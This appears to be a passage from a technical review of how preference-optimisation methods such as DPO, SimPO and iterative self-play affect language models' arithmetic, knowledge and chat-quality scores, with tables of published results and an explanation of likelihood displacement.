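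Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *LSC-DPO*, where they repeated the Base pipeline with eleven methods on Llama-3-8B and on Qwen3-8B, a later model from Alibaba. (Their own method, LSC-DPO, adjusts DPO's β during training so that the loss stays responsive to further learning.) MMLU moved by at most one point on either model, and ARC rose on both under every method except ORPO and SLiC-HF, which also has an SFT term.

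However, the stability of MMLU scores depends partly on the prompt. When Meng and colleagues included five worked examples, a released SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 0.6 points below the starting model. When they later tested the same checkpoint without examples, it scored 54.9, against 61.7 for the starting model. The model probably still had most of the knowledge, since the loss nearly disappeared with five examples, but the test without examples is closer to what happens when a user simply asks a question.

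Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, trained for longer, making five passes over about 73,000 fixed comparisons with models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They then averaged accuracy on ten language tasks, mostly common sense and reading but also including MMLU and a multiple-choice mathematics test. The main term in their MMPO method raises the probability of both answers in a pair, with a stronger push on the chosen one. A second term, similar to DPO's, widens the gap between the two probabilities. The table shows each method at the checkpoint with its highest win rate. The win rate is how often two judge models picked the trained model's answers over the starting model's, corrected for answer length.

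| Parameters | MMPO win rate | MMPO accuracy | DPO win rate | DPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 68.1 | 34.1 | 16.3 | 32.8 |
| 360 million | 67.5 | 36.5 | 71.8 | 35.0 |
| 1 billion | 67.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 | 43.7 |
| 8 billion | 63.4 | 54.8 | 64.5 | 57.4 |

Najafi and Fyshe conclude that MMPO preserves general ability better than DPO. Their results for the two smallest models fit that conclusion, but at 8 billion parameters DPO did better on both measures. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the researchers tuned the learning rate (the size of each update) separately for each method, and the rate they chose for the 8-billion-parameter model was ten times higher for MMPO than for DPO.

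The smallest model, with 135 million parameters, scores 33%. Guessing would score about 29% on this mix of tasks, so its accuracy has little room to fall. Its accuracy figures suggest little harm from DPO, but the judges preferred the starting model to the DPO version about five times in six.

### Mathematics

GSM8K scores are far more volatile. They fell in 29 of the 36 runs by Meng and colleagues, and in 16 of those 29 they fell by more than four points. The test has 1,319 questions, so sampling error could account for a change of two or three points. Both Instruct models lost points under all nine methods, and the Llama one lost 24.8 under R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty. ORPO, which Meng and colleagues single out as the method that preserves GSM8K scores, raised them on the Base models but lowered them by 3.6 points on the Mistral Instruct model and 4.1 on the Llama one.

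Two other groups have since run GSM8K on the same or similar models. The next table gives the change in score from the starting model, in points. The 2024 rows are from Meng and colleagues, the 2025 rows from Liu, Yu and colleagues, and the 2026 rows from Qu and colleagues. *FocalPO*, the 2025 paper, tested a DPO variant that gives less weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly.

| Starting model | Year | DPO | SimPO | KTO | ORPO |
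|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 2024 | −6.4 | −5.9 | +10.4 | +14.0 |
| Mistral-7B Base | 2025 | −7.0 | −7.3 | +7.8 | +4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, better ranking | 2024 | −14.2 | −13.0 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, better ranking | 2025 | −0.3 | −5.0 | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 2024 | −7.7 | −14.8 | −7.4 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 2026 | +5.8 | +3.3 | +4.2 | −4.9 |
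| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | +2.3 | +2.7 | +2.8 | −14.7 |

The Mistral losses under DPO and SimPO recur at about the same size, and the FocalPO version of that model lost 5.8 points. (The KTO and ORPO models in the 2025 Mistral row came from other developers, so they are not true repeats.)

The Llama Instruct rows are more troubling because both papers tested the same SimPO, KTO and ORPO checkpoints. Liu and colleagues downloaded the ones that Meng and colleagues had released after ranking the training answers with a better reward model. Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA scores agree with the originals to within 0.1 point, but on GSM8K they measured a loss of 5.0 points for SimPO instead of 13.0, and a starting model score of 75.7 instead of 68.7. In the later test without worked examples, Meng and colleagues measured a loss of 21.1 points for the same SimPO checkpoint. They mention mismatched chat templates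 as one possible cause of the losses they saw. The way a program extracts the final number could be another, but nobody has isolated the reason.

On the Llama Base model, all four score changes reverse sign between 2024 and 2026. Qu and colleagues trained their own copies of the model, so both training and testing differ. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ throughout, while Meng and colleagues had used 6 × 10⁻⁷ for SimPO, but that difference seems too small to turn a loss of 14.8 points into a gain of 3.3. Qu and colleagues also ran released SimPO checkpoints through their own tests and call the results "highly similar", but they print no figures. They probably mean similar to the scores of their own copies, because they cite the check as support for their conclusion that abilities survive. In that case, much of the 2024 loss came from the 2024 test procedure. If they mean similar to the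 2024 scores, the two sets of training runs really did differ.

It is no longer safe to say that preference optimisation generally harms arithmetic in models of this size, but some methods still do. R-DPO lowered the Llama Base model's score by 7.1 points in 2024 and 9.6 in 2026. Including an SFT term does not guarantee against such losses, since ORPO has one and still lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points.

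### Instruction following

None of these comparisons includes IFEval. Their main substitute is AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. On the Llama Instruct model, Meng and colleagues raised the length-corrected win rate from 26.0% to 28.5% with ORPO, 33.1% with KTO, 40.3% with DPO and 44.7% with SimPO.

On both Llama models in the original comparison, the five methods with the highest win rates also lost the most on GSM8K. These were SimPO, R-DPO, DPO, KTO and IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the answers. They were the only five without an SFT term, so the table is not enough to tell whether that term preserved arithmetic ability in the other four methods or whether those methods changed the model less.

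The gains in chat quality can also depend on the test. In 2024, SimPO raised the Llama Base model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, from 3.3% to 23.4%. OpenAI has since retired the model that judged the answers. When Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge for eight of the released preference-trained models, all eight scored below the SFT model's 26.4%, with SimPO at 20.1% and DPO at 16.3%. Their own retrained models still improved on AlpacaEval 2, mostly by a wide margin, so the reversal does not show that the training failed. But it makes any estimate of how much arithmetic ability is lost for a given gain in chat quality hard to trust.

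### Model, preference data or learning rate?

In the 2024 table, Llama models seem to lose more arithmetic ability than Mistral models, but they were also trained at higher learning rates. Meng and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method and model. For SimPO, they used 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the two Mistral models, which lost 5.9 and 5.2 points on GSM8K, and 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the two Llama models, which lost 14.8 and 18.0 points. If they chose the rates by chat scores, as seems likely, they may have selected settings that harm arithmetic.

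After users complained that the released Llama models had become worse at GSM8K and MMLU, Meng and colleagues varied the learning rate. They also applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google. All the GSM8K and MMLU scores below were measured without worked examples.

| Model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
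| | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | before training | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

For Llama, the lower learning rates improved the win rate considerably with little loss on GSM8K. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the win rate rose by 18.6 points and GSM8K fell by 1.5. Doubling the learning rate raised the win rate by another 9.1 points but lowered GSM8K by a further 19.6. This comparison is the strongest evidence on causes in any of these papers, because only the learning rate changed.

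Gemma lost nothing on GSM8K when trained at the highest learning rate, so the learning rate is not the whole explanation. Both models were trained on their own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by the same reward model. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two checkpoints. That is plausible, but the same learning rate can change two networks by different amounts, and each model learned from different answers. Measuring each model's KL divergence from its starting point would help separate these possibilities.

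Gemma models do not always keep their benchmark scores after preference training. Yamamoto and Kawahara taught models from three families new facts about events and people, then trained them with SD-DPO, their method that reverses the preference for pairs in which the rejected answer is factually correct. During the SD-DPO stage, the average over six tests changed by +0.2 points on Qwen3-8B, −1.3 on Llama-3.1-8B and −2.1 on Gemma4-E2B. GSM8K scores fell further, by 4.4 points on Llama and 4.6 on Gemma, but rose by 0.3 on Qwen. Gemma also lost 3.0 points on MMLU. With ordinary DPO, the six-test average rose by 0.9 points on Qwen and 0.3 on Gemma.

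Two features of the design probably kept the averages close to zero. General preference data made up half of the training material, and the change was measured from a model that the previous stage had already damaged. Llama's GSM8K score had fallen from 77.3% to 51.8% before preference training began. The comparison between model families is also weak because each model generated its own rejected answers. About 15% of these were factually wrong for Llama, 13% for Qwen and 73% for Gemma, so the training signal differed considerably between the three models.

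Qu and colleagues held more constant, training Llama and Qwen models on the same comparisons at the same learning rate. Neither family was consistently more fragile. GSM8K scores rose for both under DPO, KTO and SimPO, but R-DPO lowered Llama's score by 9.6 points and raised Qwen's by 2.1, while ORPO lowered Qwen's score three times as much as Llama's.

The quality of the preference data has a smaller but visible effect. When Meng and colleagues switched to the better reward model for the Llama Instruct answers, the drop in GSM8K score shrank from 18.9 to 14.2 points for DPO and from 11.7 to 2.3 for KTO. Chat win rates also rose, so a larger gain in chat does not have to come with a larger loss in arithmetic.

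How far training moves a model may matter more than any one of these factors. In one set of experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yamamoto and Kawahara tracked the six-test average during training. All but one of the runs on the full, unfiltered data ended 1.4 to 1.6 points down, whatever the loss or learning rate. The exception, an ordinary DPO run, lost only 0.2 points, but its accuracy on the questions it was meant to improve had barely changed either. A report of no alignment tax is therefore of little use unless it also shows that the training achieved something.

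### Are academic benchmarks beside the point?

Liu and colleagues respond to the losses in their table by arguing that general benchmarks are "somewhat unrelated to the specific goals of alignment", which they describe as helpfulness, truthfulness and consistency with what the user wants. They have a point, because few people would choose a chat model for half a point on MMLU, and an unchanged GSM8K score is no evidence that a model has become more helpful. A developer who judged preference methods only by such tests would do best to skip preference training.

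But the argument does not justify a large loss. TruthfulQA, one of the six tests in that table, measures a goal on Liu and colleagues' own list. Their example of a more helpful answer is also, in effect, a school word problem about how long it would take to walk around the world. The DPO model's answer was 335 days, based on walking nonstop at 5 km/h. The FocalPO model's answer assumed eight hours of walking a day and came to about 1,002 days, which Liu and colleagues prefer as more realistic. A model that has become much worse at arithmetic will give worse answers to such questions, and the people who complained to Meng and colleagues had evidently noticed this.

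## Do losses build up over repeated rounds?

In published results, losses do not grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Meng and colleagues gave a Mistral chat model one round of SimPO, and its GSM8K score fell by 5.2 points. At that rate, three rounds would lower the score by nearly 16 points. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, put a later release of the model through three rounds of iterative DPO, and its score fell by 3.8 points.

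The model was tested only after the last round, so the 3.8-point loss may have built up over several rounds or happened entirely in the first. Distinguishing between these requires running the same tests after every round, and very few research groups publish such results. Most papers on iterative training track only preference scores, such as the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

### Four methods after three rounds

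In each round of the Mistral experiment, the current model wrote eight answers to every prompt. A second model, trained to compare two answers at a time, picked a winner and a loser in a small tournament. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of training the model on the results.

Iterative DPO applies the usual DPO loss to each round's pairs. The other three methods treat training as a game between two language models, in which a model scores when the judge prefers its answer. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a model that no other model can beat more than half the time. These methods do not need the Bradley–Terry assumption that every answer has a single reward, which cannot describe circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A).

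SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), sets a target for each answer separately:

L_SPPO = E[ ( log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − η · ( P(y beats π_t) − ½ ) )² ]

Here π_t is the model at the start of round t, P is the estimated chance that answer y beats another answer from that model, and η sets the size of the step. An answer that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same, while one that wins more often should become more likely. DPO controls only the gap between two answers, so it can widen that gap while lowering the probability of both.

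INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), learns from pairs, so it avoids estimating P. Its game also penalises moving away from a fixed reference model. ONPO, the new method in the 2025 paper, drops that penalty and trains twice per round on the same pairs. The first pass updates an auxiliary model. The second pass uses that model as its reference and prepares for the next round by assuming that the next opponent will resemble the current one.

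The table gives accuracy in per cent. WinoGrande is a common-sense test in which the model fills a gap in a sentence.

| Test | Before training | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO | ONPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.5 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.4 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| GPQA | 30.1 | 29.6 | 28.7 | 28.8 | 30.4 |
| HellaSwag | 83.5 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| WinoGrande | 74.2 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
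| TruthfulQA | 59.7 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| Mean | 54.6 | 54.3 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 |

Iterative DPO lowered the mean by only 0.3 points, but its GSM8K score fell by 3.8 points and its TruthfulQA score rose by 4.3. Every method raised TruthfulQA and lowered the mean of the other five tests, by 1.2 points for both iterative DPO and INPO, 0.7 for SPPO and 0.2 for ONPO.

The evidence of a loss is weaker on GSM8K than on MMLU-Pro. If the two GSM8K scores came from independent samples of 1,319 problems, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points, and the drop is about twice that. A paired comparison would probably have a smaller standard error, 1.2 points if one problem in five changed between right and wrong. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so even the cautious assumption of independent samples gives a standard error of 0.6 points, and iterative DPO lowered the score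 by four times that.

ONPO lost the least overall and gained the most in chat quality, so a larger gain in preference did not require a larger loss elsewhere. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 42.8%, against 35.3% for INPO, 33.1% for SPPO and 32.0% for iterative DPO. The ranking is uncertain because the paper reports one score per method and describes a search over step sizes only for ONPO. Still, INPO's permanent tie to a fixed reference model did not visibly help it retain old skills.

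### Scores after every round

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the fullest round-by-round record in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained OpenChat-3.5, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, for three rounds. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference model. The last column gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

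| Round | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | Mean | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66.3 | 82.8 | 63.6 | 52.5 | 80.7 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 80.4 | 63.0 | 55.1 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 78.9 | 61.4 | 57.9 | 80.6 | 66.4 | 69.0 | 42.1 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 57.6 | 80.0 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 50.5 |

Losses built up steadily only on HellaSwag, where each round's loss was smaller than the last (2.5 points, then 1.5, then 0.6). GSM8K rose slightly in round one, fell by 7.3 points in round two and barely changed in round three. The win rate rose by another 8.4 points in round three, so if preference gains alone determined the losses, that round's losses should have been much larger.

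In round one, Liu and colleagues trained the model on answers that other models had written and GPT-4 had ranked. From round two on, they trained it on its own answers and added a length penalty to the loss. Either change could have caused the fall in arithmetic performance. For instance, a length penalty might shorten the written working that a word problem needs, but they did not test this.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, also tested after every round, but only on mathematics, the skill they were training. A fall in these scores means that training has begun to harm the skill it is meant to improve, which is a different problem from an alignment tax. In each of four rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote N solutions to each problem. A program checked the final answers, and the researchers then used DPO to train the model on pairs of one accepted and one rejected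 solution. With N = 16, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 17.9% to 21.5% in the first round, then fell to 20.7% by the fourth. That decline is barely larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Wrong labels made the results worse when Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 0 in place of the correct answer on 20% of the problems. Their own method, PACE, starts with two solutions per problem. If both are wrong, the model is given its mistake and the reference answer, writes a correction, and trains on the corrected and original solutions as a pair.

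| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, N = 2 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 12.7 |
| Iterative DPO, N = 16 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| PACE | 18.3 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.4 |

Losses in the N = 2 run accelerated, from 0.9 to 2.3 and then 4.1 points, and it ended well below the untrained model. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main argument, that a wide search is dangerous because it finds solutions that pass the check by luck. The danger is real, since human readers judged 28% of accepted solutions to be false positives when two attempts had sufficed, and 49% when the model had needed five to eight. The N = 16 run also matched the false answers far more often than the N = 2 run (28.1% against 4.3%), yet its performance held up much better. Rao and colleagues attribute the collapse at N = 2 to a shortage of useful training pairs, but a shortage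 alone should leave a model's performance roughly unchanged.

They also tested other abilities, though not by round. With N = 8 and correct labels, iterative DPO left the model 0.2 points below its starting score on MMLU and slightly above it on code, TruthfulQA and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Rao and colleagues call this a "classic alignment tax" because the N = 2 model did better on most of these tests, although the N = 8 model lost almost nothing compared with the starting model.

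A third, less informative series comes from *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), which split 30,000 prompts evenly over four rounds of self-play. Several benchmarks improved while others declined. Very few other studies, including those from 2025 and 2026, test knowledge, reading or coding after every round. There is too little evidence to estimate a typical loss per round.

### Five to eight small stages

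In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with 1 to 2 billion parameters for more rounds than any study above. They first removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful answers. An automated system then wrote attack prompts suited to the model's current weaknesses, and other models scored the model's replies for safety and helpfulness. Each time the system had collected about 1,000 preference pairs, it trained the model on them with a version of DPO that gave safety nearly all the weight.

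The researchers measured safety and helpfulness after every stage, but ran general benchmarks only on the original model, the model stripped of its safety training, and the final one. The table gives the change in points from the stripped model to the final model.

| Model | Stages | HellaSwag | Lambada | MMLU | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | +3.8 | −2.2 | +0.8 | +4.2 |
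| Gemma-3-1B | 7 | +1.9 | −5.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | +2.3 | −3.5 | +0.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | +2.1 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

Saha and colleagues conclude that their method does not reduce general ability, and they report a 2.56% improvement over the base models. Elsewhere in the paper, "base" means the stripped models, but the paper's scores show an average improvement of only about 0.6% over those. The 2.56% figure fits a comparison with the original models.

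All four models became worse at guessing the last word of a passage, the task Lambada tests, and this loss again does not show up in the average. How serious it is depends on the baseline. Fine-tuning on harmful answers had raised Gemma-3's Lambada score by 6.9 points, but it is very unlikely to have taught the model to read better. As with the small Gemma model that Yamamoto and Kawahara tested, the extra training may have made the model better suited to the test's plain-text format. Compared with the original models, both Gemma models scored slightly higher on Lambada, Qwen lost 1.7 points and Llama lost 3.4. Only Llama's loss is sizeable against both baselines.

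The eight stages also involved less training than their number might suggest. They used 8,000 pairs in total, compared with roughly 60,000 in one ordinary round on UltraFeedback. The result suggests that frequent small updates need not ruin a small model, but it doesn't show what eight full-sized rounds would do.

### When preference scores turn down

Repeated rounds can eventually damage even the quality they are meant to improve. Fu and Xue (*TPMM-DPO*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on helpful answers from Anthropic's public preference data, then ran three rounds of DPO, using the model from each round as the reference for the next. After each round, the model wrote new answers to the training prompts and a reward model ranked them. To imitate careless labelling, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of the pairs.

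GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's 56.8% of the time after round one, 61.5% after round two and 59.7% after round three. On unfamiliar prompts from UltraFeedback, the win rates were 54.2%, 57.4% and 51.1%. Each test used 1,000 prompts, so the 1.8-point drop in round three on the first test is within sampling error. The 6.3-point drop on UltraFeedback is nearly three standard errors and erased most of the trained model's lead over the SFT model.

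Their remedy changes the reference model. Instead of the latest model alone, they use a weighted average of the models from all rounds so far:

θ_ref = α₀θ₀ + α₁θ₁ + … + α_tθ_t

The weights α are positive and add up to one. The method freezes the old models and learns only α, so that the averaged model favours chosen answers over rejected ones. A bonus for spreading the weight prevents one model from taking nearly all of it. The averaged model serves only as a reference, and the final model is the one trained in the last round.

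| Reference for the next round | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 2, unfamiliar | Round 3, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 61.5 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Simple average | 62.4 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| Learned average | 62.9 | 68.4 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

A simple average was enough to prevent the decline. Learning the weights added 4.7 points on familiar prompts but only 1.5 on unfamiliar ones, a gain within sampling error. The 68.4% may also be slightly inflated, because Fu and Xue appear to have chosen the strength of the bonus using these same win rates. Other strengths gave between 63.0% and 67.1%, still above ordinary iterative DPO.

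Fu and Xue argue that the decline comes from labelling errors that pass from one reference model to the next. Their control experiment partly supports this. With no labels swapped, the win rate of ordinary iterative DPO rose from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9% over three rounds. With 30% swapped, it peaked in round two and then fell. However, the learned average also raised the third-round win rate to 70.8% when no labels were swapped, so it must do something besides limiting the spread of errors.

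All these figures are preference scores. Fu and Xue did not test arithmetic, knowledge or code, so we cannot tell from their results whether the ordinary version damaged those abilities or the averaged reference protected them.

Other preference results are mixed. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), a second round of iterative DPO lowered preference scores with all three answer-generation methods the paper compared. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 69.4% to 77.4% and 85.4% over three rounds. Its developers collected 150,000 new prompts for the later rounds, whereas Fu and Xue reused theirs. Fresh prompts may well help, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

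Labels can also be bad without anyone swapping them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, traced a decline in SPPO to pairs of answers that mean nearly the same thing. The ranking model, PairRM, often declared one of them a near-certain winner, and SPPO then pushed hard to separate them. Their correction shrinks the win probability towards one half as the answers become more alike:

P_corrected = ½ + (1 − S) · (P − ½)

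S is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1. If PairRM gives one answer a 95% chance of winning but S is 0.9, the corrected probability is 54.5%, so training barely favours that answer. Chen and colleagues add a second term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. They report that the combination avoids the decline and gives Llama-3-8B a length-corrected win rate of 47.46% on AlpacaEval 2.

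### Longer answers

Similar pairs may also help explain why answers grow longer from round to round. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured an average similarity of 0.86 between chosen and rejected answers when a Mistral model had written both, against 0.64 for UltraFeedback's answers, which came from various models. They suspect that DPO overreacts to such small differences and makes answers longer as a result. In a single round, switching to the model's own answers raised the average reply from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Dividing a fixed amount of training data into more rounds improved preference scores, but iterative training lengthened answers further.

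In the OpenChat experiment, iterative DPO without a length penalty produced answers of about 5,600 characters by round three, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. Some contained meaningless repetition. The raw win rate was 57.6%, but only 45.5% after correction for length. To counter this, Liu and colleagues added the difference in length to the DPO loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β · Δ + α · ( |y_w| − |y_l| ) ) ]

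Δ is the usual DPO difference between the two log-ratios, and α was 0.02. Δ is zero at the start of a round. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term is 2 and the loss starts at 0.13, so the model learns little from the pair. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the loss starts at 2.13 and the gradient towards that answer is about seven times as strong. With this penalty, third-round answers averaged 2,045 characters and the corrected win rate reached 50.5%.

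Even with the length penalty, three rounds of DPO scored lower on Arena-Hard (20.7%) than one round of ordinary DPO (22.1%). Three rounds without the penalty scored 18.1%. Longer answers cannot fully explain the loss in arithmetic, because GSM8K scores fell in the run that kept length under control. Liu and colleagues did not publish academic scores for the run with the very long answers.

Shen and colleagues used a less direct remedy. Their loss gives a preference pair more weight when the reference model already assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, and less weight when it does not. Long answers usually have lower total probability, so this tends to limit growth in length. They also add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, as in SFT. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method had a corrected win rate of 46.2%, against 38.8% for SPPO,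 with slightly shorter answers. On Mistral-7B, the advantage was only 1.1 points, and the answers were longer than SPPO's. Both versions of Mistral-7B they tested also had severe length problems with ordinary DPO, while stronger models generally had fewer.

### Repetition, and starting again from the original model

A model can also drift in style if nothing in the loop rejects bad answers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait such as superstitious optimism or mystical warmth. In each later DPO cycle, they labelled the newest model's answers as chosen and the original model's as rejected, regardless of quality.

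When each cycle continued from the previous model, the trait could grow reliably, reaching an extreme in some runs. A judge model detected only a limited loss of coherence in most of these runs, but in the mystical warmth example the average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle. The model wrote strings of short consoling sentences such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore. You're not broken."

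Roe and colleagues then restarted every cycle from the original model, while still taking the chosen answers from the latest model. The trait's growth mostly vanished. It returned only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, and even then it stopped after the second cycle. Amplifying the trait therefore usually required carrying over the changed weights as well as the answers.

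This supports the procedure Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic in 2022, which pooled old and new comparisons and trained a new assistant each time. But the experiment concerns style, and its rule of always preferring the newest model is harsher than any a sensible pipeline would use. None of these studies used GSM8K and MMLU to compare a model trained continuously with one restarted each round on the same data, which would show whether losses of ability build up in the same way.

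## Why would learning preferences disturb other abilities?

A language model uses the same parameters for chat, arithmetic and factual recall, so an update that makes one chat answer more likely also changes how the model handles unrelated questions. DPO can therefore make arithmetic worse even though nothing in its loss rewards bad arithmetic. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update, shows that DPO controls these side effects only loosely.

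### The DPO gradient

For a single preference pair, call the expression inside the logistic function the margin:

m = β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]

The loss is then −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model stays frozen, so it contributes nothing to the gradient of m. By the chain rule,

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

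The factor β · σ(−m) is the pair's weight. It equals β/2 at the start of training, rises towards β if the model drifts towards the rejected answer, and shrinks towards zero as the model moves towards the chosen one. The weight shrinks more slowly when β is lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

The part in square brackets sets the direction of the update. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so one term pushes up the probability of the chosen answer and the other pushes down the probability of the rejected one.

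### How a chosen answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If β = 0.1 and the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 2 while that of the rejected answer falls by 5, the gap grows by 3, so m is 0.3. The loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.554, even though the chosen answer has become about seven times less likely. The loss would have fallen by the same amount if the log-probability of the chosen answer had risen by 3 and that of the rejected answer had not changed.

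Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. It seems odd, since the gradient contains a term that raises the chosen answer. But both terms act on the same parameters. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small update changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first term comes from pushing the chosen answer up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. When the answers are alike, the second term can be larger than the first. In a hypothetical two-parameter model with g_w = (1, 1) and g_l = (3, 1), the chosen answer changes by 2 − 4 = −2 and the rejected one by 4 − 10 = −6, so both fall while the gap widens by 4.

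Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score of the same form from the model's hidden representations of the two answers. They tested it by training three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with the score varying between groups. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups where the paired answers were more similar, and rose in the least similar group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

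The effect on a user depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place, which is harmless. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which largely cancels when training pushes one up and the other down, so the update can end up favouring an unrelated or opposite word.

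The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own answers, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

### Pushing down unlikely answers

Softmax, the function that turns a model's token scores into probabilities, adds to the problem. A gradient step against one token lowers that token's score and raises the other tokens' scores, each in proportion to its own current probability, so the most probable of the others gains the most. The table shows this for four invented tokens and a step size of 1.

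| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

If B is the right answer, pushing down the already unlikely D makes the model worse, even though the training step didn't involve B. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and use it to explain why running DPO too long on other models' answers makes even the desired answers less likely. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), adds that rejected answers written by the model itself tend to be ones it was already likely to give. Training on them is closer to the last column, where the probability taken from A spreads over the alternatives.

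### Does displacement explain lost benchmark scores?

Displacement is common enough to be a possible cause. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that one pass of DPO over 92,900 pairs of summaries made Llama-3-8B-Instruct much less likely to produce a significant portion of the chosen summaries. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to the decline in mathematics performance after DPO, arguing that a problem has only a few correct answers. When a correct answer loses probability, that probability will probably go to a wrong one.

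That is a good argument about problems in the training data, but displacement is measured on training answers, while GSM8K tests other questions. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement often does no harm to general benchmark scores, because preference training has often improved those scores.

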